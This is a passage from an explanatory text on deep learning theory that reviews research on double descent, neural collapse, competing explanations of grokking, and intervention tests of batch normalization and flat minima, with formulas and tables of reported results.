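Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the peak in networks closer to everyday practice: ResNet-18s, five-layer convolutional networks and transformers for translation. They varied the width of each and trained for a long time, mostly without weight decay or dropout. In many runs they also assigned random wrong labels to up to 20% of the training images and kept those labels fixed throughout training.

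| Data | Network | Wrong labels | Peak as width grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, SGD | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, Adam | none | yes | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 or convolutional | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet-18 or convolutional | none | yes | no |
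| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| Translation | Transformer | none | yes | no |

Test error can peak as width increases even without wrong labels, although wrong labels make the peak higher. The peak in test error over training time appeared only with wrong labels. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that peak again in newly trained convolutional networks with 20% wrong labels, but only in those wide enough to fit the training set.

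Nakkiran and colleagues put width and training time on one scale by defining effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no training error. They expect test error to peak when this number is close to the number of examples in use. Wrong labels and augmentation both make the training set harder to fit, and both moved the peak to wider networks, as the hypothesis predicts. But the hypothesis is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how close the two numbers must be.

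More data also moves the peak to larger networks, which can make a given network perform worse. Translation transformers of some sizes did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. Convolutional networks in a certain range of widths, trained to completion on CIFAR-10, did not improve with four times as much data.

### The peak in linear regression

The same peak appears in linear regression, where we can calculate its height. Suppose a response depends on p features plus noise, and we have n samples. The features are independent Gaussian variables with the same variance, so the inputs are isotropic, or alike in every direction. If p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the samples exactly. Among these, the minimum-norm solution has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and gradient descent finds it if it starts from zero.

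Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact expected error. Its variance part, which comes from fitting the noise, is the following multiple of the noise variance:

p/(n − p − 1) if p ≤ n − 2, and n/(p − n − 1) if p ≥ n + 2

Between these ranges it is infinite. The error also has a bias part, which is the share 1 − n/p of the signal that the solution misses when p exceeds n. With 100 samples, this gives:

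| Features | Variance, in noise units | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 110 | 11 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

(An approximation for large samples in Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, gives 9 and 10 units at 90 and 110 features.)

The peak comes from directions in which the samples barely vary. Each direction has a singular value s, which is larger the more the samples vary along it. The direction adds 1/s² noise units to the variance, so one with s = 0.1 adds 100 units. When the number of features p is close to the number of samples n, at least one singular value is usually tiny, and the model can fit the noise along that direction only with a very large coefficient. With many more features than samples, the minimum-norm solution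 can spread the fit over all the features, and the coefficients shrink. In an example from Belkin and colleagues, a curve through ten points had a coefficient norm of about 695 with 40 random features and 159 with 4,000, and the second curve was visibly smoother.

Lower variance alone doesn't make the largest model the best. With 1,000 features, the solution misses 90% of the signal because 100 samples cover only 100 of the 1,000 directions. Hastie and colleagues show that if every model includes all the relevant features, as in the table, the lowest error comes before the peak.

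A large model can have the lowest error if the smaller ones leave out relevant features. In one example from the *Two models* paper, 100 features matter, there are 40 samples, and the signal is 25 times as strong as the noise. If the signal's variance is 1, the formula gives an error of 1.04 with no features, about 26 with 38 features chosen at random, and 0.67 with all 100. But if the most useful features are added first, the best model has no more features than samples. The second descent can therefore reach the lowest error when there are many features and nobody knows which ones matter.

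The formula also shows how extra data can hurt, the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With 100 features, going from 50 samples to 90 raises the variance from about 1 times the noise variance to 10 times.

### How regularization removes the peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, much like weight decay in a network. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that with isotropic Gaussian inputs and the best λ, adding samples never increases the expected error. They proved the same about increasing model size in a closely related setting.

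The algebra shows why. If σ² is the noise variance and ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true coefficients, the best penalty is λ = pσ²/‖β‖², and the error beyond the unavoidable noise is the expected value of

Σ σ²/(s² + λ)

where the sum runs over all p directions. Without the penalty, a tiny s makes the variance explode. With it, no direction can contribute more than σ²/λ, so the total can't exceed ‖β‖², which is the error from always predicting zero. A new sample can only raise the singular values or leave them unchanged, so it can't increase any term.

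The proof does not extend to all data, since the same paper gives a counterexample with non-Gaussian inputs and varying noise levels, where more data hurts even with the best penalty. In its experiments with convolutional networks, well-tuned weight decay can remove the peak, but a default value may not be enough. In the 2019 experiments, the test error of convolutional networks trained with weight decay and 20% wrong labels still peaked as either width or training time increased. A penalty is also not always useful. Hastie and colleagues describe a case where most of the signal lies in the directions in which the inputs vary most, and the best penalty for very large models approaches zero.

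Early stopping, which ends training when held-out error stops improving, usually removes the peak in test error because the network never fits the noise. *Deep Double Descent* reports one exception, in which ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels still showed a peak as width increased, even when training stopped at the point of lowest test error.

Large language models seldom show double descent. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that the reason may be regularization, including early stopping and the mild regularizing effect of SGD. Single-pass training is probably at least as important. A model that reads each passage once has to predict it before learning from it, so its training loss measures performance on new text and can't approach zero. Compute-optimal scaling also increases the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so larger runs don't get closer to interpolation.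 The translation transformers that did show double descent had small datasets and saw each sentence many times. The smooth scaling curves of language models are therefore weak evidence about training on a small dataset for hundreds of passes.

### Is parameter count the wrong axis?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) object that the horizontal axis of some well-known plots combines two quantities. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent for decision trees, which classify an example by a series of yes-or-no questions. They first grew a single tree by adding leaves, which are the tree's final answers. Once the tree fitted the data and could grow no further, they averaged more and more trees. The error only falls when it is plotted against the number of trees alone. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by changing when they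 switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

They found a hidden switch in linear regression. Beyond n features, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to compressing all the features into n combinations and fitting ordinary least squares to those. Further features improve the combinations without adding fitted coefficients. The group therefore proposed counting the effective parameters a model uses on new inputs, and the curves fold back into a U when plotted against that count. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extended the measure to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and found that larger networks don't necessarily learn more complex functions.

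The objection changes the explanation of double descent more than the finding itself. Nakkiran and colleagues changed only the width or training time of their deep networks, with no switch of method, and the error still peaked. Engineers can directly set a network's width but not its effective parameter count, so a peak in error as width grows still matters to them. For least squares, the effective count is also just the variance multiplied by n, so the noise part of the error must rise with it. But Curth and colleagues are right that the raw parameter count is a poor measure of complexity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) takes a similar view, accepting double descent and attributing the second descent to a fall in effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in the weights that the data determine.

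Anyone making a claim about double descent should therefore state what increases (width, training time or data), how close training error gets to zero, how many labels are wrong, and how the experimenter chose the regularization and the stopping point. There is strong evidence that test error peaks as width increases when training continues to interpolation with little regularization and the data are noisy or hard to fit. Anyone claiming a peak over training time should also mention wrong labels, because the runs without them had no such peak.

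### What collapses in neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho examined what happens when training continues well after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training set. They trained three families of image networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, with the same number of examples in every class. Four changes appeared together in the last hidden layer and the output weights:

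- The vectors for each class shrank towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all classes, became equally long and equally far apart.
- The output weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer increasingly matched the class with the nearest mean.

Equally spaced means form a regular simplex, the generalization of an equilateral triangle. The angle between them follows from the number of classes, K. Suppose K vectors of length 1 add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, and setting this to zero gives

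c = −1/(K − 1)

With two classes, the directions are opposite. With three, they are 120 degrees apart, and with ten, about 96 degrees. For K classes, this arrangement makes the smallest angle between any two directions as large as possible.

### Deriving the simplex from the loss

Several groups, including Mixon, Parshall and Pi in 2020 and Fang, He, Long and Su in 2021, derived this geometry from a much simpler problem. They ignored the network below its last hidden layer and treated each example's last-layer vector as something the optimizer could set freely. If the columns of H are these vectors and W holds the output weights, the simplified training problem is to minimize

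loss(WH) + ½λ₁‖W‖² + ½λ₂‖H‖²

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of weight decay. With cross-entropy and equal class sizes, the derivation can go as follows:

1. Replace all the vectors of one class by their average. Cross-entropy is convex, so the average loss doesn't rise, while the penalty falls unless the vectors were already equal. The best solution therefore has a single vector per class.
2. Let M hold these K class vectors, so that Z = WM holds the scores that each class receives. For any given Z, the lowest possible penalty is proportional to the sum of Z's singular values. This is also convex, so the whole problem is convex in Z.
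3. Swapping the names of two classes changes nothing. Averaging a best solution over all such swaps can't make a convex objective worse, so there is a best Z with one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else.
4. Adding a constant to all the scores for an example doesn't change its probabilities. The penalty is lowest when the scores add up to zero, and this leaves Z = α(I − J/K), where I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones and α is a positive number.

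Splitting this Z into W and M with the lowest penalty makes the class vectors a regular simplex and aligns the output weights with them. The argument holds only if the last hidden layer has at least K − 1 units and weight decay is weak enough that the best α is not zero. Weight decay may not be necessary, since later work on the simplified problem found that gradient descent also tends towards the simplex without it.

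The simplified problem leaves out the input images, so it predicts the same simplex whether the labels are correct or random. In 2021, Zhihui Zhu and colleagues found collapse in large enough networks trained on random labels. Collapse on the training set is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything useful. In 2022, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran also found that the vectors of test examples don't collapse in the same way.

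The simplified model also leaves out the layers that produce the vectors, though recent theory has begun to include them. In 2025, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli proved that in deep ResNets and transformers with weight decay, the solutions with the lowest regularized loss are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to full collapse as depth grows. This supports the simplified model but doesn't show that ordinary training reaches those solutions.

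There is good evidence that, in the last hidden layer, a classifier's vectors for its training examples approach the corners of a regular simplex if the K classes are balanced, the layer has at least K − 1 units, and training continues well past zero training error, usually with weight decay. The derivation shows which parts of the pattern should still hold when one of these conditions fails.

### Unequal classes, regression and language models

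When classes differ in size, only step 3 fails, because swapping a large class with a small one changes the loss. Each class should still shrink to a point, but the points need not be equally spaced. Fang and colleagues found that once the imbalance passes a certain level, the output weights of the small classes merge into a single direction. This effect, which they called minority collapse, leaves the network unable to distinguish those classes.

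Regression has no classes, so collapse takes a different form there. In 2024, Andriopoulos and colleagues found that when networks learned to predict several numbers at once, on tasks such as robot control, their last-layer vectors settled into a subspace with as many dimensions as there were numbers to predict. Weight decay explains this, because it removes any part of a vector that doesn't affect the output. Their theory predicts no such collapse without weight decay.

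Language models violate nearly every condition for neural collapse. Each possible next token is a class, and some tokens are thousands of times more common than others. The same context can have several correct continuations, so the error can't reach zero. A regular simplex for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 49,999 dimensions, but the last hidden layer usually has a few thousand.

In 2024, Wu and Papyan looked for partial neural collapse in small transformers they trained on TinyStories. Larger models and longer training brought the vectors closer to several of the collapse patterns, and models closer to those patterns tended to have lower validation loss. Larger size and longer training also lower the loss, so most of that correlation could arise even if collapse has no effect on loss. They also reported some relation between collapse and loss that was independent of scale, but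 this is much weaker evidence than the image experiments provide for the full pattern.

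## How to compare rival explanations of delayed generalization

Researchers have proposed at least four explanations for grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Experiments support each one, so the way to compare them is to ask what each predicts when an experimenter changes the training.

### The first report

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer to fill in tables of operations on a limited set of symbols. Most of the operations were modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for instance, 6 divided by 4 is 50, because 4 × 50 = 200, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 97. The network received each number as a separate symbol that did not indicate the number's size, so it had to learn the structure from examples.

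In the best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible equations. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy hardly changed for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25% to 30% of the table of all combinations, each percentage point of data removed lengthened the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%, which compounds to a delay five to eight times as long over five points. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose at closer to the same time.

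"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" reported that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most of the other training methods tested. But the paper's best-known run used no weight decay, because the researchers wanted to show how late generalization can begin. Any explanation that makes weight decay essential therefore conflicts with the first published example of delayed generalization.

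### A memorizing circuit and a generalizing one

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network learns when it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. Test accuracy rose after about 10,000 steps.

The trained network treats each number as an angle. To add a and b, it adds their angles, then gives each possible answer c a score made of terms like

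cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This equals 1 when c is the right answer. The network uses five values of k, called key frequencies, and their cosines peak together only at the right answer. When the experimenters removed the directions for these frequencies from the last step of the calculation, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they kept only those directions, the loss fell by half.

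Once the researchers knew the key frequencies, they could measure how much the network relied on them at earlier checkpoints. The network memorized the training set in the first 1,400 steps. From then until about step 9,400, it built the angle calculation, but test accuracy stayed low because the memorized answers still interfered. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorization. Four other seeds went through the same phases at different times.

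Nobody could have used this method to forecast the jump, because the key frequencies differ between seeds and the researchers identified them from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that researchers typically derive these measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) turned this picture into a theory that makes predictions. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one computation. In their account, the network learns a memorizing circuit quickly and a generalizing circuit slowly. Weight decay favours the circuit they call more efficient, which is the one that produces the same scores with smaller weights.

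Each new training example is one more thing to memorize, so the memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows. The generalizing circuit already handles new examples. Let M(D) be the squared size of the weights needed to memorize D examples, and G the squared size needed to generalize. Weight decay of strength λ adds a penalty proportional to λM(D) for one circuit and λG for the other. The two are equal at a critical dataset size where

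M(D) = G

Since λ cancels, the critical size should not depend on how strong the weight decay is. A network that has already grokked should therefore go back to memorizing if it continues training on a small enough part of its data.

Varma and colleagues found this reversal and called it ungrokking. As they reduced the dataset, final test accuracy dropped sharply from near-perfect to near zero, at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay. They repeated the result on many other tasks. They also looked for networks that would settle between the two solutions near the critical size, and at least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, one of them at 83% test accuracy. This second result is weaker support because the theory allowed for such runs without requiring them.

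The account has difficulty explaining grokking when weight decay is zero. Nanda and colleagues saw neither grokking nor the generalizing circuit without weight decay, but their standard runs lasted 40,000 steps, and the network in the first report of grokking had barely begun to improve after 100,000. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may favor efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does.

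### Weights that start too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay to the overall size of the weights. Many large settings of the weights fit the training data, but the settings that generalize lie near one particular size, w_c. A network that starts with larger weights quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data and generalizes badly. Weight decay then shrinks the weights slowly. If they start at size w₀ and the decay strength is γ, their size after time t is about w₀e^(−γt), so they reach w_c after

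t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

Reducing γ from 1 to 0.03 should therefore make the wait about 33 times longer.

They tested this by training one small network to imitate another. When the initial weights were twice the standard size, the network never generalized without weight decay, generalized late with a little, and generalized sooner with more. The delay was inversely proportional to γ, as the formula predicts. At half the standard size, it always generalized quickly. (Nanda and colleagues also write that weaker decay slows grokking, but the step counts they print beside that claim run the other way, so this experiment is better evidence.)

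The same method also delayed generalization on other kinds of data. Liu and colleagues enlarged the initial weights and trained on 1,000 of MNIST's 60,000 digits, 1,000 film reviews, and 200 molecules. The effect was weak for the reviews. For the molecules, it appeared without weight decay, which the formula alone doesn't explain.

Networks trained on arithmetic grok from ordinary initial weights. Liu and colleagues found that the weights of these networks grow while the networks memorize and shrink again when they generalize. Holding the weights at a small fixed size almost eliminated the delay in generalization.

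### Features that start to change late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that large weights matter only because they delay changes in a network's features. If the weights w stay close to their initial values w₀, the output f is approximately

f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀)

In lazy training, the gradient ∇f(w₀) acts as a fixed set of features, and the network learns only how to combine them. It can fit its training data and still fail on new examples if the initial features suit the task poorly. In the rich phase, the features also change, and the network can find a solution that generalizes.

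Learning a quadratic function of D inputs shows why generalization can be delayed. A lazy network, whose features barely change, needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that changes its features can learn the function from on the order of D. With 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, only the second network has enough data, and it will generalize late if its features change late.

The group controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a number α. When α is large, the network can fit the data with tiny changes to its weights, so its features barely change. Reducing α shortened and then eliminated the delay on MNIST with Liu and colleagues' enlarged weights, even though the initial weights stayed the same size. It also reduced the delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

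They also found a counterexample to explanations based on shrinking weights. A network with one hidden layer, trained on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent on squared error and no weight decay, grokked while its weights grew.

In another experiment they kept α fixed and changed the task. They ranked possible sets of labels by how well the initial features suited them. The network generalized at once on the best-suited set, grokked on the 70th, and never generalized on the 100th. This is good evidence for their account, because they had calculated the ranking from the untrained network.

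### When rounding stops the learning

None of these accounts explains why grokking without weight decay is easy to produce in some networks and hard in others. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a reason in the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The softmax function divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. When a computer adds a small number to a much larger one, rounding can erase the small one. In the usual 32-bit format, this happens once the right answer's score leads the others by about 16, and in 64-bit format by about 36. The loss is then exactly zero, the correct answer no longer produces a gradient, and useful learning stops. They call this softmax collapse.

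Scores get that large because, once every training answer is right, the easiest way to reduce cross-entropy is to multiply all the scores by a constant greater than one. This makes the network more confident without changing any answer. In many networks, scaling up all the weights has this effect, and the group found that after memorization the updates pointed largely in that direction. These updates displace the ones that would improve the solution, which would explain both why generalization is delayed and why learning eventually stops.

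The group tried three remedies, all without weight decay:

- Higher precision in the softmax postponed the collapse and raised test accuracy on larger training sets. With 40% of the pairs, even 64-bit precision produced no grokking.
- StableMax, a replacement for softmax that grows in a straight line where softmax grows exponentially, did produce grokking with 40% of the pairs. The weights grew substantially as the network generalized.
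- An optimizer that removes the part of each gradient parallel to the weights eliminated the delay. One version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

Only the first remedy changes precision alone. StableMax is mathematically the same as compressing the scores with a logarithm and then applying ordinary softmax, so it would change training even on a computer with perfect precision, and it might work partly for that reason. The third remedy keeps the size of the weights roughly constant, much as Liu and colleagues held it fixed, so its success supports both accounts. In a separate test, the group deliberately set the correct answer's gradient to zero, and generalization stopped in a very similar way. This is the clearest evidence that the missing gradients matter.

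### Predictions side by side

"Untested" in this table means that the papers proposing an explanation did not test it in that way.

| Explanation | Weight decay is zero | Initial weights are smaller | Dataset passes a critical size | Precision rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing circuits | No switch unless something else favours efficiency. None seen with 30% of the data; very late grokking in the first report with 50% | No clear prediction; untested | Generalizing wins above it, memorizing below. Found, including ungrokking | No prediction; untested |
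| Large initial weights | Large weights never generalize. Found when one network imitated another, but not for molecules | Little or no delay. Found | Generalization becomes possible, then faster. Found on MNIST | No prediction; untested |
| Late feature change | Grokking still possible. Found with squared error | Shorter delay. Found | Too little data never generalizes, plenty generalizes at once. Found for quadratic functions | No prediction; untested |
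| Softmax collapse | Learning stops early under cross-entropy. Found on small datasets | Later collapse; untested on its own | Later collapse, so more progress. Found | Later collapse. Found on larger datasets, but no grokking with 40% of the pairs |

The dataset column does little to distinguish the explanations, because all four imply that more data helps. The exception is ungrokking, which only the circuit account predicted. Varying numerical precision could distinguish them better. Someone could rerun the circuit experiments without weight decay, in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, on a dataset just large enough for the network to generalize. A difference between the results would show how much of weight decay's apparent importance comes from preventing collapse.

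### Which accounts can be true together

The claim that grokking requires weight decay or shrinking weights is false. Kumar and colleagues' counterexample, the StableMax runs and the first report of grokking all contradict it. Varma and colleagues claim only that efficiency is part of the explanation when weight decay is present, which the counterexamples do not contradict.

Liu and colleagues' account differs from Kumar and colleagues' on whether the size of the weights matters in itself. The MNIST experiment favours Kumar and colleagues' account, because the delay vanished even though the initial weights stayed the same size. But it doesn't fully settle the matter, because Kumar and colleagues found that in a two-layer network, multiplying the output by α has nearly the same effect as multiplying every initial weight by √α. A defender of Liu and colleagues' account could therefore say that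 weight size matters relative to the output scale, a version that would be hard to distinguish from laziness. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalization as unclear.

The circuit and feature accounts mostly describe one process at different levels. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a lazy network finds the memorizing solution with its initial features. It would then build the generalizing circuit from features it learns later. But only the circuit account explains why a network that already has good features should return to memorizing, and only the feature account explains why output scale should control the delay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two mathematically. In its analysis, the network first fits the data quickly in the lazy regime, then drifts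 slowly towards solutions with smaller weights that still fit.

Softmax collapse is also compatible with this account. Earlier theory shows that, for many networks, gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps moving towards the solution with the largest scores for a given weight size, even after the network gets every training example right. This is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency, and they cite the same theory as a possible reason for grokking without weight decay. The rounding errors in softmax collapse would stop this movement early. So efficiency may determine which solution training approaches, while numerical precision may affect whether training reaches it. But softmax collapse can't explain all grokking, because networks trained on squared error, which doesn't use softmax, also grok.

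Prieto and colleagues also cite work by Mallinar and colleagues, who found grokking in models that are neither neural networks nor trained by gradient descent. This finding counts against any explanation that depends on the details of neural networks or gradient descent. It fits most easily with late feature change, since those models also learn features.

No account yet predicts reliably how long the delay will be. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) calls this the unresolved question and proposes a law based on weight size. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives the delay in a simple solvable model, where the delay depends jointly on initialization, regularization, signal strength and the number of examples per dimension. If real networks are similar, researchers who vary only one of these factors will keep finding different "causes".

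Grokking also depends on model size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares how fast networks of different sizes memorize and generalize, and finds that the range of sizes that grok consistently gets narrower as the modulus grows. For moduli 193, 197 and 199, none of the sampled sizes showed a delay in all ten seeds. Grokking is well replicated on modular arithmetic, but a given setup may produce it with only some seeds.

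### Beyond small artificial tasks

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is an edge case. They note that researchers have produced it on images and text by greatly enlarging the initial weights, and that attempts to find the standard form in realistic settings have failed. They also point out that grokking is loosely defined. Researchers consider an effect more like grokking if the gap is longer, the training accuracy is nearer to perfect and the jump is more abrupt, but nobody has set a minimum for any of these. The jump also depends partly on the measure used, as with emergent abilities.

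Even within arithmetic, the delay depends on how the experimenter encodes the numbers. Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual one-symbol-per-number code with random strings of 14 binary digits, which made the examples harder to memorize. Training and test accuracy then rose together. Someone who finds no grokking on modular addition may therefore have used a different encoding.

Limited data seems to be essential to delayed generalization. Nanda and colleagues trained transformers on three other tasks, including five-digit addition and copying repeated sequences. The networks grokked when they trained repeatedly on only 512 or 700 examples, but training and test loss fell together when every step used fresh examples. Single-pass pretraining of language models is closer to training on fresh examples.

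### Claims about language model pretraining

Two recent papers report grokking, or something like it, in pretraining, but neither uses the original definition. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) states that the definition has to be adapted because pretraining makes roughly one pass over mixed web text and the model must then handle many different tasks. In the original experiments, the training and test sets came from the same table, and the delay was the time between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy. In pretraining, loss on some of the text may level off before the model has seen the rest, and a later improvement on a benchmark may come from text the model saw in the meantime.

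Pretraining has no split between training and test data. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) construct a stand-in based on the model's exposure to particular phrases. They use pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and identify in each pair the shortest phrase that contains the contrast and its relevant context. They report delayed generalization on all five grammatical phenomena they examined. After the delay, the model's internal representations also became better predictors of whether a sentence was grammatical.

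This result is rightly called an analogue of the original finding. Many ordinary learners would show a delay between handling familiar phrases and applying the rule to others, since examples of a rule usually have to accumulate before the rule is reliable. The original finding was much more specific. Training accuracy was near perfect while test accuracy was at chance, and generalization could take a thousand times longer than memorization.

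If the two effects share a cause, reducing the output scale or changing the weight decay during pretraining should change the length of the grammatical delay, as it does in arithmetic. An experimenter testing this would have to compare checkpoints with the same overall loss, because either change could also make the whole model learn faster or slower.

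## What happens when the supposed cause is removed

Some of the best evidence about grokking came from interventions, in which researchers remove or change one proposed cause, keep everything else the same, and check whether the effect remains. For example, they changed the scale of a network's output and left its initial weights alone. Researchers can run the same kind of test on any explanation that names a cause.

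The difficult part of removing a supposed cause is keeping everything else the same. For instance, larger batches make the gradient less noisy, but they also reduce the number of training steps per pass through the data. If an effect then disappears, either change could be responsible.

### Batch normalization with unstable inputs

Each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it, so a training step that changes the early layers also changes what the later ones receive. Batch normalization keeps part of this constant. If a unit produces the values x₁ to x_m on a batch of m examples, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the method replaces each value with

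yᵢ = γ(xᵢ − μ)/σ + β

Normalization turns the values 2, 4 and 6 into about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. It turns 4, 8 and 12 into the same numbers, so doubling the weights that feed the unit doesn't change its output. The network then multiplies the normalized values by γ and adds β. It learns both during training, so it can undo the normalization if that helps.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) reported in *Batch Normalization* that adding normalization layers to an image classifier let it reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. They argued that layers learn slowly when the distribution of their inputs keeps changing, which they called internal covariate shift. In their account, normalization fixes the mean and variance of the inputs, so each layer no longer has to keep readjusting.

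In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this by making the inputs unstable again. They trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise added after each normalization layer. The noise shifted the mean and variance of the normalized values, and its distribution changed at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in the network without normalization.

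The noisy network trained almost as fast as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and both did much better than the plain network. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so the noise was strong enough to matter. Each normalization layer may remove some of the noise from the layers before it, but the measured inputs were still less stable than the plain network's. Stable inputs therefore can't be what made training faster.

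Santurkar and colleagues also tested a broader definition of covariate shift, in case the mean and variance are the wrong things to measure. They computed a layer's gradient, updated all the layers before it, and computed the gradient again. If batch normalization reduced the disturbance from earlier layers, the two gradients should be more alike with it than without it, but they were often less alike. In a 25-layer linear network, the gradients hardly changed without batch normalization and were almost uncorrelated when it was used, although the normalized network trained far better.

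### Does a smoother loss explain the speed?

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. When they moved the weights along the gradient, both the loss and the gradient changed less in the normalized network. Early in training, the gradient changed about 100 times as much in the network without normalization. If the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, the optimizer can safely take larger steps.

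They also proved a result for a single layer. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's m outputs in the plain network, and let x̂ be the normalized outputs. With batch normalization, the squared length of the gradient is at most

(γ²/σ²) × [‖g‖² − (1/m)(Σgᵢ)² − (1/m)(g · x̂)²]

The two subtracted terms remove the parts of the gradient that would shift all of a unit's values together or stretch them all by the same factor, because normalization cancels both changes. The factor in front also shrinks the gradient if σ is larger than γ, and Santurkar and colleagues found that σ tends to be large in practice.

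The explanation that batch normalization helps by smoothing the loss has weaker support than the case against covariate shift. The proof treats γ and β as constants and compares two networks with identical weights at one moment, but the weights of networks with and without batch normalization soon diverge in training. The main experiments used VGG and linear networks. The group left out ResNets because their shortcut connections seem to bring similar benefits, which would have confused the comparison. More importantly, no experiment made the loss rough again while keeping batch normalization, which is the kind of test that ruled against the covariate shift explanation.

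The closest test of smoothing on its own replaced the standard deviation in batch normalization with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. These methods also smoothed the loss and trained about as well as batch normalization, even though they made the input distributions shift more than in a network without normalization. This is further evidence against the original explanation, that batch normalization helps by reducing this shift. But all of these methods also make a unit's output independent of the length of its weight vector, so the results can't separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of that property.

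*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) asks whether a smoother loss is the real reason batch normalization speeds up training. It points out that weight normalization, which normalizes the weights instead of the units' outputs, speeds up training in a similar way. In its account, training is easier because the optimizer can adjust the length and direction of a weight vector separately. Both accounts could be right, since separating length from direction may help make the loss smoother.

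### Flat minima and large batches

A minimum is flat if its sharpness is low. Many researchers have suspected that flat minima generalize better. One argument is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss only slightly at a flat minimum.

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of 10% of the training data, until the loss stopped improving. They measured sharpness by finding the highest loss in a small box around the final weights and recording the increase as a percentage of one plus the loss at the final weights.

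| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
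| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Large batches gave a sharper minimum and lower test accuracy in every case. Keskar and colleagues concluded that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima, and that networks trained with large batches stay in those minima and therefore generalize worse.

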